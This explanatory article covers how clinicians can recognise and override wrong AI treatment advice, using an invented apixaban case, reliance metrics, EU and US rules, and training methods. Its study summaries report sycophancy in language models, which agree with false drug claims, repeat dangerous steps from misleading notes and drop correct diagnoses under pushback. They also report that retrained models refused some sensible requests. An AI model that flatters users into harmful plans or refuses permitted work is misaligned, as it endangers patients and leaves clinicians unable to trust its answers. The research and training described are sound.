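# Training clinicians to recognise and override wrong AI treatment recommendations

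## How AI treatment advice goes wrong, and what overriding it involves

An AI treatment recommendation is a drug, dose, test or management step that software proposes to a clinician, who then decides whether to act on it. An override is a clinician's decision to reject, change or stop a recommendation. Some recommendations are wrong, and health services rely on overrides to keep them from reaching patients. Training programmes try to make clinicians better at overriding. AI experts build, validate, deploy or monitor clinical AI systems, usually without clinical training. Their choices determine which errors reach the clinician and how visible those errors are.

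### From patient data to signed order

Recommendations reach prescribers in several ways. A dose-suggesting model uses measurements such as weight, kidney function and earlier drug levels to calculate a dose of a drug such as insulin or an antibiotic. A prescribing alert interrupts when the prescriber enters an order that matches a known hazard, such as an allergy. A large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating AI system behind ChatGPT, answers questions typed in ordinary language. Some hospitals connect an LLM to the patient's record so that its answers can draw on notes and test results.

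Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 82 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. Her doctor wants to start apixaban, a drug that slows clotting. The usual dose for this purpose is 5 mg twice a day, but the drug's label specifies 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a blood creatinine (a marker of kidney function) of 1.5 mg per decilitre or more.

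Mrs Hale's creatinine is normal, and her record lists her weight as 68 kg, which a nurse entered two years ago. From these values, the software finds one condition met and proposes 5 mg as a ready-made order that needs only a signature. The doctor signs, a pharmacist reviews the order, and Mrs Hale takes the tablets home. But she now weighs 57 kg, so she meets two conditions and should have 2.5 mg. The full dose exposes her to a needless risk of bleeding. The software calculated correctly from an outdated weight, and neither the doctor nor the pharmacist caught the error because they saw a standard dose of a standard drug.

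### What it takes to spot each kind of error

Lists of AI errors tend to describe the output. For instance, *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, a paper for patients and clinicians, distinguishes incorrect, incomplete, outdated and fabricated information.

 For training it is more useful to ask what a clinician would need in order to catch the error.

To catch a false fact, a clinician needs medical knowledge or a good reference source. An LLM might state that apixaban is safe to take with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that lowers the level of apixaban in the blood and so weakens its protection against stroke. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, note that LLMs remain prone to fluent but inaccurate statements, so a clinician cannot spot the error from the wording.

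To catch a wrong dose, the clinician must also remember what the drug is for. Ten milligrams of apixaban twice a day is the correct starting dose for a new clot in the leg, but it is four times what Mrs Hale should have. A prescriber who remembers only that 10 mg can be a correct dose of apixaban may approve it.

Clinicians cannot detect missing or outdated patient data from knowledge of pharmacology alone. The proposed 5 mg dose suits the patient described in the record, and only someone who looks at Mrs Hale, or at the date beside her weight, can see that the record doesn't match her. The clinician at the bedside has the clearest advantage over the software with this kind of error.

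When a patient is unlike those the system was built on, the clinician needs to know which cases its developers trained and tested it on. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the example of a screening tool trained during a dengue outbreak, which would later overdiagnose dengue and miss more common illnesses. They built two versions of such a tool, one with too many dengue cases in its training data, and had 46 lay people use both to sort invented patients into cold, influenza and dengue. The skewed version disrupted the participants' sense of when to rely on the advice. This evidence is indirect, because the participants were lay people making diagnoses rather than doctors prescribing. Mrs Hale would face a similar problem if the developers of a dose model had few patients over 80 in their data, and her chart would not show this.

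Clinicians can recognise AI advice based on an outdated guideline only if they know what has changed and how recent the system's information is. Guidelines once accepted aspirin for some patients with atrial fibrillation, but current ones advise against using it in place of a drug like apixaban. A doctor who trained under the old guidelines is unlikely to object when an AI recommends aspirin, because the advice matches what she learned.

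When a recommendation omits a step, everything on the screen may still be correct. The assistant proposes the right dose but doesn't mention that the ibuprofen Mrs Hale buys for her knee adds to her risk of bleeding. To notice the omission, the clinician needs her own idea of what a complete plan contains.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can identify, from random ones, which do not. They argue that if all errors were random, people should always follow a system that performs better than they do on average and never follow one that performs worse. Clinicians can still catch some random errors, however, by checking a drug label or weighing the patient. These checks take time, so it helps prescribers to know where a system tends to fail.

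### Errors that the clinician's own question induces

The way a clinician words her question can lead an LLM to give a wrong answer. If Mrs Hale's doctor asks the assistant to confirm that 5 mg is right, it may agree and give reasons, even if the dose is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this tendency in an almost pure form. They took 50 drugs with one brand name and one generic name each, and five models that could match such names almost perfectly. Then they made requests that contradicted the match, such as a note telling people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol had new side effects. The two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produced the false text 50 times out of 50, and Llama3-8B 47 times. The most resistant model,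 Llama3-70B, refused 21 requests. (The press release, Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, presents 42% as the lowest rate of compliance; by the paper's count it is a rate of refusal.)

The models did much better when the prompt explicitly allowed them to refuse and cued them to recall the facts first. With this prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused with the correct reason in 47 of 50 cases. Llama3-8B also refused more often, but mostly without the correct reason. The researchers then retrained two of the models on 300 illogical requests paired with refusals. When tested on cancer drugs outside that training set, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 requests, up from 12 before retraining.

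Retraining also led the models to refuse some sensible requests. Of 20 such requests, the retrained GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama3-8B fulfilled 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals. Clinicians on a busy ward might disagree, although 20 requests are too few to settle the matter.

A doctor is more likely to share a plausible but mistaken plan with the assistant than to ask for a switch from Tylenol to acetaminophen. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied how a clinician's input affects models in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran each case 20 times through 21 variants of eight models, where each variant was a model set to do a particular amount of reasoning before answering. Each variant received the case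 alone, with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and with misleading notes. These notes left out the true diagnosis and proposed steps, some of them dangerous, that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly choose.

The expert's notes raised the share of answers containing the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. The researchers concede that part of that gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list included the answer. The misleading notes lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 10.4 for GPT-5 without added reasoning, but hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting.

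For treatment, the proposed next steps matter more. Clinicians graded each bad step in the misleading notes by the worst harm it could do. Averaged over the variants, the models repeated 58.4% of the steps that could cause mild harm and 32.1% of those that could kill. A step counted as repeated if it appeared in any of the 20 runs, so the risk in a single conversation is lower. Only 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in more than half of the runs. The scores for individual models are also coarse, because the percentages suggest there were 27 potentially fatal steps, so each step changes a model's score by almost four points.

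Newer models repeated fewer potentially fatal steps than older ones but were still not safe. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps, GPT-5 at its high setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting 11.1%. Models that resisted bad input could also resist correction. Lopez and colleagues simulated a clinician arguing with the model about the diagnosis, and GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one in 97% of cases. The GPT-5 variants with added reasoning did so in only about 6 or 7%, but when their initial diagnosis was wrong, a correct argument changed it in just over a quarter of cases. When such a model disagrees with a doctor, the doctor therefore learns little about which of them is right. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis more often after a bare assertion (73.9% of cases) than after the same assertion with supporting reasons (42.9%).

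How the clinician phrases her input also matters. When Lopez and colleagues added a sentence stating that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the diagnostic accuracy they had lost because of the misleading notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 regained most of it. The models also repeated mildly and moderately harmful steps much less often, but GPT-5 did not consistently improve on the potentially fatal ones.

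Most of this evidence comes from simulated exchanges about diagnosis and the next steps in a patient's care, and it may not apply to drug doses. Lopez and colleagues found a similar effect in a dataset of real clinicians working with GPT-4o. The share of the model's answers that had at least three next steps in common with the clinician's rose from 12.6% to 75.2% once the model had seen the clinician's reasoning. The newest models they tested date from 2025, and neither study covers models released in 2026.

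To catch an induced error, a clinician has to suspect that her own prompt caused it. If she suggested the answer, the model's agreement is weak evidence that it is right. Danielle Bitterman, the senior researcher on the drug-name study, argues in the Mass General Brigham release that training for clinicians and patients should expose the typical errors of these models. Trainers can easily demonstrate this one by asking a model the same question with and without a wrong suggestion.

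### The steps of an override

Overriding the order for Mrs Hale involves noticing, checking, deciding, acting and recording, and the attempt can break down at any of these points.

Noticing means starting to doubt the AI's advice, perhaps because Mrs Hale's coat hangs loosely on her. Experiments often study this step with planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers put into AI advice to see whether clinicians find them.

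Checking gives the clinician evidence on whether the doubt is justified. For Mrs Hale, that means weighing her and reading the drug label. An LLM's answer with citations takes more work to check. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides this work into three tasks: confirming that the sources exist and contain the claim, judging whether the model has interpreted them correctly, and asking whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and fits this patient. Ashoo, a physician, finds the first task straightforward and doubts that anyone has time for the last. A clinician can therefore confirm that every citation is genuine and still accept a wrong recommendation.

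Deciding whether to override a recommendation takes judgement as well as checking, because a check does not always give a clear answer. If Mrs Hale had weighed 60.5 kg, the label would have supported the full dose, but a doctor who knew that she was losing weight every month might have wanted to see her again soon. Keeping a correct recommendation after a proper check is as good an outcome as overriding a wrong one.

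Acting means changing the order before the patient takes the drug. The software may require a reason or a senior colleague's approval. If a junior doctor finds the error but cannot change the order, or is afraid to, Mrs Hale stays on 5 mg. Worry about liability can also influence clinicians at this stage.

Busy clinicians skip the step of recording why they overrode the AI. From a note such as "weight 57 kg today, dose reduced", the pharmacist can see why the order differs from the proposal, and the AI experts can see that the system is reading old weights. A note that says only "clinical judgement" gives them neither piece of information. Someone also has to correct the weight in the record, or the next calculation will repeat the error.

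### Errors of commission and omission, and appropriate reliance

If Mrs Hale bleeds because her doctor followed the advice to give 5 mg, that is a commission error, meaning harm done by following wrong advice. If she bleeds because the software did not flag the ibuprofen and nobody else thought of it, that is an omission error, or a problem missed because the system did not flag it. Practice at judging recommendations will not by itself prepare clinicians for omission errors, because there is nothing on the screen to reject.

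Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can produce both kinds of error. A wrong final decision does not prove automation bias, because a clinician may check the advice carefully and still lack the knowledge to spot the error.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. Unlike trust, which is an attitude, reliance in this sense is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a person may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option. A questionnaire about trust in AI therefore cannot show whether a clinician would have stopped the order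 for Mrs Hale.

### Measuring reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring the two parts of appropriate reliance separately. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the clinician was initially wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong.

RAIR = cases first wrong, AI right, finally right ÷ all cases first wrong, AI right

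RSR = cases first right, AI wrong, finally right ÷ all cases first right, AI wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows 100 invented prescribing decisions. For each one, the clinician wrote down a treatment choice, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final choice.

| First decision | AI advice | Cases | Finally right | Finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
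| Wrong | Right | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **All** | | **100** | **79** | **21** |

RAIR is 13 ÷ 20, or 0.65, and RSR is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60. The clinician would have been right 70 times alone and finished with 79, although in four cases she abandoned a correct treatment after seeing the AI's advice. A colleague who accepted all the advice would have an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0 and would finish with 80 right, so overall accuracy can be higher for a clinician who never catches an AI error than for one who tries to. Ignoring the AI altogether would leave the total at 70, and perfect discrimination would raise it to 90.

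Schemmer and colleagues also use "appropriate reliance" in a stricter sense, to mean that the human and the AI together outperform either alone. The clinician in the table does not meet this definition, with 79 against the AI's 80.

Chanda and colleagues measured an RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6% among 46 physicians answering dermatology questions. The RSR is based on only 48 decisions, and its confidence interval is 51.0% to 78.4%. They say automation bias would appear as a high RAIR with an RSR close to zero.

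Both measures require an independent first decision, a treatment choice that the clinician records before seeing the AI's advice. Without the first column of the table, the clinician would seem to have accepted good advice in 73 of 80 cases, or 91%, but in 60 of those she had already made the right choice. She would seem to have resisted bad advice in only 6 of 20 cases, or 30%, but in 10 of the 20 she had already made the wrong choice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the two ways of counting. The older one counts those 10 cases as over-reliance, while the method of Schemmer and colleagues excludes them because nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the AI or on her own mistake.

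These measures have limits. They work only when there is an agreed right answer, which exists for the dose of apixaban but often not for a choice between two reasonable drugs. They count a trivial error the same as a fatal one. Von Felten and colleagues also observed that repeated use of an AI tool could shift people's estimates even before they saw its advice on a new case, so a first decision may be less independent of the AI than it looks.

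### Why the clinician is the expected safeguard

A clinician can examine the patient, holds a licence that a regulator can withdraw, and signs the order before it takes effect. Professional bodies and lawmakers have based their approach to AI on these facts. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors, published a policy on AI in April 2024. Ashoo reports that the policy holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. It accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still requires her to interpret the output and justify her decision.

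The European Union's AI Act of 2024 originally required both providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, such as hospitals, who use them, to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. This meant knowledge of how AI systems are built, tested and used, and of how they fail. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened that duty in July 2026, partly because of the burden on smaller enterprises, according to its recitals. Under the new Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, taking into account their staff's training and the people on whom the system will be used. They need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A hospital can therefore meet Article 4 by offering suitable training, without showing that any of its doctors can recognise a wrong dose.

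Two further articles of the AI Act deal more directly with overriding, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. The requirement for authority is relevant to the junior doctor who could not change the order. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative often falls outside the high-risk class, because its maker does not offer it as a medical device.

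The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but a new paragraph in Article 2 lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for AI in certain regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent protection. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* puts the delay at 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 12 months for the products in Annex I, which usually covers medical devices. For now, only the softened Article 4 binds European hospitals, while Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply.

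In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets several conditions. One is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA's guidance on decision support explains how the agency applies these conditions.

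That condition fits a dose rule like the one for apixaban, which a doctor can read and apply herself, but it fits an LLM less well. Ashoo observes that the explanation accompanying an LLM's recommendation is itself generated text and may not record how the model arrived at the answer. A doctor who reviews the explanation may be judging a plausible argument for 5 mg that omits the actual cause of the recommendation, a weight recorded two years ago.

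## What clinicians should be taught: knowledge of AI or practice at catching its errors

Three kinds of training could have prepared Mrs Hale's doctor for the wrong apixaban order. A course on how dose software works might have taught her that it uses the weight in the record, however old the entry is. Practice on faulty orders might have given her the habit of checking the date of that weight. And if she had kept working out apixaban doses herself, seeing a thin 82-year-old might have prompted her to weigh the patient. Each approach has advocates, and all three compete for the same few hours in the curriculum.

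### The case for AI literacy

Advocates of AI literacy hold that clinicians cannot judge a recommendation without knowing something about the system that produced it. A recommended dose or an alert for one patient does not show whose records the developers used, what they trained the system to predict, or how often it is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts a case in which knowledge of AI would have mattered. Obermeyer and colleagues audited a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict spending as a stand-in for illness. But in the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underrated Black patients' needs. When the auditors simulated a version that predicted illness itself, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A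 doctor could have asked what the program predicted, but she could not have found the flaw by looking at one patient's score, however good her clinical judgement.

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. The interviewees named training among the conditions for using AI safely, and their worries included wrong doses and missed drug interactions.

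*AIFM-ed Curriculum Framework for Postgraduate Family Medicine Education on Artificial Intelligence* (Tolentino, Hersson-Edery and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a course for future family doctors in Canada might contain. The team reviewed existing AI curricula, then held online discussions with eight educators and six residents (doctors in specialty training). The framework covers the course's purpose, learning objectives, content, order of topics and teaching methods.

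The objectives follow the seven roles that Canadian medical education uses to describe a competent doctor. As a medical expert, the resident should be able to explain basic AI concepts, use a tool and understand its output, decide when another resource would be better, and recognise bias, such as in a skin-diagnosis tool trained mainly on images of lighter skin. As a communicator, she should explain the tool and its results to patients, and as a leader, she should analyse incidents involving AI to prevent harm to patients. The four content headings are AI and data science, ethics and law, clinical applications, and the appraisal of tools.

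Family medicine training in Canada lasts 24 months, and both educators and residents called the present curriculum very heavy. The educators would teach knowledge of AI in the first year and clinical skills with AI in the second, with an optional third year for enthusiasts. The residents cared most about using the tools. One said that residents "do not need or want to learn the history of ChatGPT" but do want to learn to write effective prompts.

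None of AIFM-ed's objectives is specifically about rejecting a wrong recommendation. The closest ones concern bias, the choice between an AI tool and another resource, and the analysis of incidents. The residents wanted a simple assessment focused on participation and exposure, while the educators preferred Kirkpatrick's model, which runs from learners' reactions to changes in their behaviour and in results. Tolentino and colleagues left the evaluation of the curriculum to later research, so AIFM-ed is based on what 14 informed people thought residents should learn, without evidence that learning it makes prescribing safer.

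Kelly, Forgie and Walker (2026), in *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education*, think Canada no longer lacks objectives for teaching medical students about AI. Another group has listed 82 things these students should learn, yet in a survey they cite, 85% of students reported no formal AI education. They blame reformers for changing one part of the system at a time, and propose working on three parts together: the teachers, the learning environment, and the rules and examinations.

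For the first lever, they propose that, at a minimum, each medical school have a clinician who leads AI teaching for half a day to a day a week and a module of three or four sessions for other teachers, and that each core clinical placement have at least one supervisor who understands AI. For the learning environment, students would work with AI outputs in a simulated patient record, once before their clinical placements and once during them. Examiners would devote 5 to 10% of written and practical examinations to AI, and students would have to show that they can use AI tools safely under supervision before graduating or gaining a licence. In the United States, the equivalent changes would involve the national licensing examination and the Liaison Committee on Medical Education, the accrediting body co-sponsored by the Association of American Medical Colleges.

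Kelly and colleagues predict that new courses without trained teachers or examinations will remain electives that depend on local enthusiasts, and that examination questions without practice will lead students to memorise terminology. These are hypotheses, as nobody has yet compared schools that made all three changes with schools that made only one.

Kelly and colleagues argue that doctors need training even as AI tools become very easy to use, because easy tools still lead to automation bias and fluent output can hide shallow reasoning.

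### What literacy buys: the meaning of an alert

Knowing how developers measure performance can help a clinician judge how likely an alert is to be true. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. To work out how likely an alert is to be true, the clinician needs both figures and the prevalence, which is the share of her own patients who have the condition.

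Share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that calls for prompt antibiotics. Sánchez reports an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, which found a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Only 12% of the alerts were true. These figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to two invented wards, one with more sepsis and one with less.

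| Setting | Patients with sepsis per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward with more sepsis | 200 | 66 | 136 | 33% |
| As in the evaluation | 66 | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| Ward with less sepsis | 20 | 7 | 167 | 4% |

In the bottom row, a smaller share of alerts is correct because there are fewer true cases to find and almost the same number of healthy patients to flag by mistake. The software is no worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A hospital that validated a tool in intensive care and then switched it on everywhere would see the same drop. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may change too, because patients on a quieter ward may have milder or earlier disease.

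The same calculation shows that the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that a patient does not have sepsis. On the ward with less sepsis, 2% of all patients have the condition, compared with about 1.6% of those the software does not flag. A doctor who knows this will not treat the lack of an alert as reassurance, which gives her some protection against omission errors.

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, describe a related ability they call "calibration literacy". This means understanding how well a system's predicted risks match what happens to patients, and recognising that a stated probability may not hold for someone who is older or sicker than the patients in the training data, or is treated in a different kind of hospital.

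Even a doctor who fully understands calibration has to look at the patients to know which 7 of the 174 alerts on her ward are true. People who favour rehearsal think training should begin with looking at patients.

### The case for rehearsal

Supporters of practice argue that catching an error is a skill, like intubating a patient, that lectures alone cannot teach. A doctor may be able to define automation bias and still sign a ready-made order at the end of a long shift. Supporters can point to a trial, described by Sánchez, in which wrong advice from an LLM misled physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

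In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, Hayes (2026) argues that if radiographers, who operate scanners, are no longer made to pause and think at work, their training must make them do so. Older software gave them a result to review before they took the next step. "Agentic" systems carry out a series of steps, such as retrieving earlier scans, choosing a protocol and adjusting the settings, before anyone looks. Hayes fears that staff will lose the moments at which they used to stop and think, and will accept results without examining them, a habit he calls cognitive surrender.

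His main proposal is a simulation with planted faults, in which the learner must detect the fault, question the system's output, correct it and document what she did. One of his examples would make a suitable exercise. A patient needs a scan of the arteries in the lungs, for which staff inject a contrast agent that can be risky for people with poor kidney function. The scanner's software sets the protocol in advance. The radiographer notices the kidney problem, lowers the dose of contrast and records the change.

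To turn this into an exercise, the instructor sets the simulated scanner to propose the standard dose despite a poor kidney result in the chart. She mixes this case with others where the settings are correct, so that a learner can't pass by changing every setting. Nobody tells the learner which case is faulty or how many faults there are.

The learner detects the fault by comparing the proposed settings with the patient's chart and seeing that they do not fit. She then questions the output by finding out whether the software used the latest kidney result, an old one or none, and whether any other setting depended on the same value. She corrects the fault before the simulated injection begins, either by changing the dose or by stopping the procedure and calling the radiologist. In her note, she records what the system proposed, what she changed and why.

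In the debriefing, the instructor asks the learner to explain her decisions about the correct cases as well. Besides speed and accuracy, Hayes would mark the quality of the explanation and whether the learner's trust in the system matched its performance. He would also test overrides in objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), in which candidates move between timed stations and perform a clinical task at each. A station for prescribers could use Mrs Hale's chart, with the old weight as the planted error and a simulated patient in loose clothes.

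Hayes presents no data on whether this works. The studies he cites found that virtual-reality training improved radiography students' clinical performance and helped hospital staff reduce their exposure to radiation. He acknowledges that the effect on cognitive surrender "requires direct empirical investigation". He also founded Virtual Medical Coaching, which makes simulation software for radiography, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

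Medical students can practise the same skill without special equipment. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggest giving students a case and an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses, some of which sound plausible but contradict how the body works. Students have to find these and explain why they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues describe a second-year exercise in which students change a patient's vital signs, other illnesses and social history and see how the AI's sepsis score changes. They write down why they accept or override the recommendation, then discuss it with a teacher.

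Invented faults have two drawbacks. Learners who know that a session is about AI errors will search harder than they would in ordinary work, and instructors can plant only the faults they have thought of. Fosset and colleagues propose that clinicians instead work through past cases from a period when a growing share of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false. The clinicians would look for signs of alert fatigue, the tendency to stop attending to alerts after too many false ones, and practise reasoning about whether to override.

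That reasoning compares the harm a false alarm would do to the patient with the harm a missed case would do. When 12% of alerts are true, there are about seven false alerts for each true one. If the doctor knew nothing else about her patients, starting treatment at every alert would make sense only if missing one case of sepsis did more than about seven times as much harm as treating one patient needlessly. On the ward where 4% are true, it would have to do about 24 times as much. But she usually knows more, or can find out by examining the patient, and the exercise gives her practice in using that knowledge to revise her estimate of whether an alert is true.

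Because the hospital knows how each past case ended, the instructor can also show participants the patients whose correct alerts they would have dismissed. Fosset and colleagues suggest that hospitals build libraries of AI-assisted decisions, annotated with their outcomes, so that staff from several professions can study why predictions were wrong. They expect such simulation to add little to the cost of existing programmes, but they do not report results from any simulation of this kind.

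### The case for staying able to treat without AI

Others think that both approaches assume the clinician could have treated the patient without AI, and that this ability is what is most at risk. To see that 5 mg of apixaban is wrong for Mrs Hale, a doctor needs some idea of what would be right. Sánchez suggests that this matters most when AI gives a finished conclusion. A doctor can look at a spot that software marks on a scan, but to check an open-ended diagnosis or treatment plan, she has to do much of the reasoning she would have needed to reach it alone. He hypothesises that this is why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with complex diagnosis.

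*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) adds that clinicians tend to turn to an LLM when a problem is complex or outside their expertise, which is when they are least able to judge its answer. It warns that this could be a case of the "blind leading the blind".

A clinician might lack the necessary skill in three ways. Deskilling is the loss of a skill she once had. A doctor who knew the three conditions for the lower dose of apixaban may forget them after years of accepting the software's proposals. Mis-skilling is the reinforcement of wrong behaviour or reasoning, as when a resident sees 5 mg proposed so often that she thinks it is the dose for everyone. Never-skilling affects trainees who rely on AI before they have learned to do the task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a student who has an LLM list the possible causes of every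 patient's breathlessness and so never learns to tell heart disease from lung disease.

They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a clinician delegates retrieval or paperwork to AI so she can concentrate on the clinical problem, from cognitive outsourcing, in which she delegates the reasoning itself. They want medical students to focus first on how diseases and drugs work, so that they can judge whether an AI's answer is plausible. For example, a student who understands that low weight and poor kidney function can both raise the level of apixaban in the blood has a reason to question the full dose, even if she has forgotten the exact cut-offs for reducing it.

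Clinicians who already have the skill need to keep using it. Hunton and colleagues suggest having trainees manage a set proportion of cases, such as one in five, without AI, following the example of pilots who sometimes fly manually to stay in practice. One in five is only an example, and a skill that a doctor rarely needs may require more deliberate practice than one she uses every day.

#### Supervising a trainee who uses AI

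Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin published DEFT-AI, a method for supervisors whose trainees use AI, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the trainee states her own reasoning before she reviews the AI's. The conversation about Mrs Hale's order might go as follows.

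1. Diagnosis. The supervisor asks the trainee what is wrong with Mrs Hale, which treatment she would choose and at what dose. Once the trainee has committed herself, they look at the software's proposal and at how she has used the tool.
2. Evidence. The trainee gives the facts behind her own choice and then those behind the software's. She has to say where the weight of 68 kg came from, and whether anyone has tested the software on patients over 80.
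3. Feedback. The supervisor lets the trainee look for the gap in her reasoning first, and then says what she did well and what she missed.
4. Teaching. They draw out something that applies beyond this patient, such as the conditions for the lower dose, or the fact that a calculated dose is only as current as the measurements behind it.
5. Recommendation. The supervisor advises the trainee on how to use the tool next time. She might let her rely on its arithmetic once she has confirmed the patient's weight, age and creatinine.

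Hunton and colleagues provide questions that a supervisor can ask at four stages of AI use, with exercises for each. The table paraphrases them.

| Stage | What can go wrong | What the supervisor asks | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use AI | The trainee consults it by reflex or picks an unsuitable tool | Why AI for this problem, and is there evidence that this tool is safe and effective for it? | Discuss cases in which AI is and is not appropriate |
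| Writing the prompt | Missing facts or a leading question shape the answer | What did you put in, and what might you have left out? | Compare the answers to different prompts about one case |
| Interpreting the answer | A fluent answer goes unchecked | What would you verify before acting, and how? | Judge AI answers against known correct ones |
| Deciding on treatment | The trainee defers to the AI | How would you know if it were wrong, and what would you do next? | Defend a final decision without appealing to the AI |

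Asking the trainee about her prompt can reveal an error that she caused herself. It also helps the supervisor judge a good plan, which may have come from a leading question and a lucky guess. The supervisor could not tell this from the final order alone.

These conversations depend on the supervisor. Hunton and colleagues point out that trainees may use AI tools better than their teachers do, and that a supervisor facing an unfamiliar problem may be unsure of her own answer. She may then need to consult a reference book or a specialist as much as the trainee does.

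#### Does using AI erode skill?

Much of the concern about deskilling rests on a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. Sánchez reports that in one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they did not.

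Budzyń and colleagues studied how 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had become used to it. They retrospectively compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI.

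However, the study did not randomly assign endoscopists or patients, and it had no comparison group working without AI over the same months. After AI was introduced, doctors may have examined a different mix of patients without it, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Sánchez searched for other direct studies of this question, found none, and treats the result as an early signal. It applies even less directly to prescribing, because spotting a growth on a moving image has little in common with choosing a dose.

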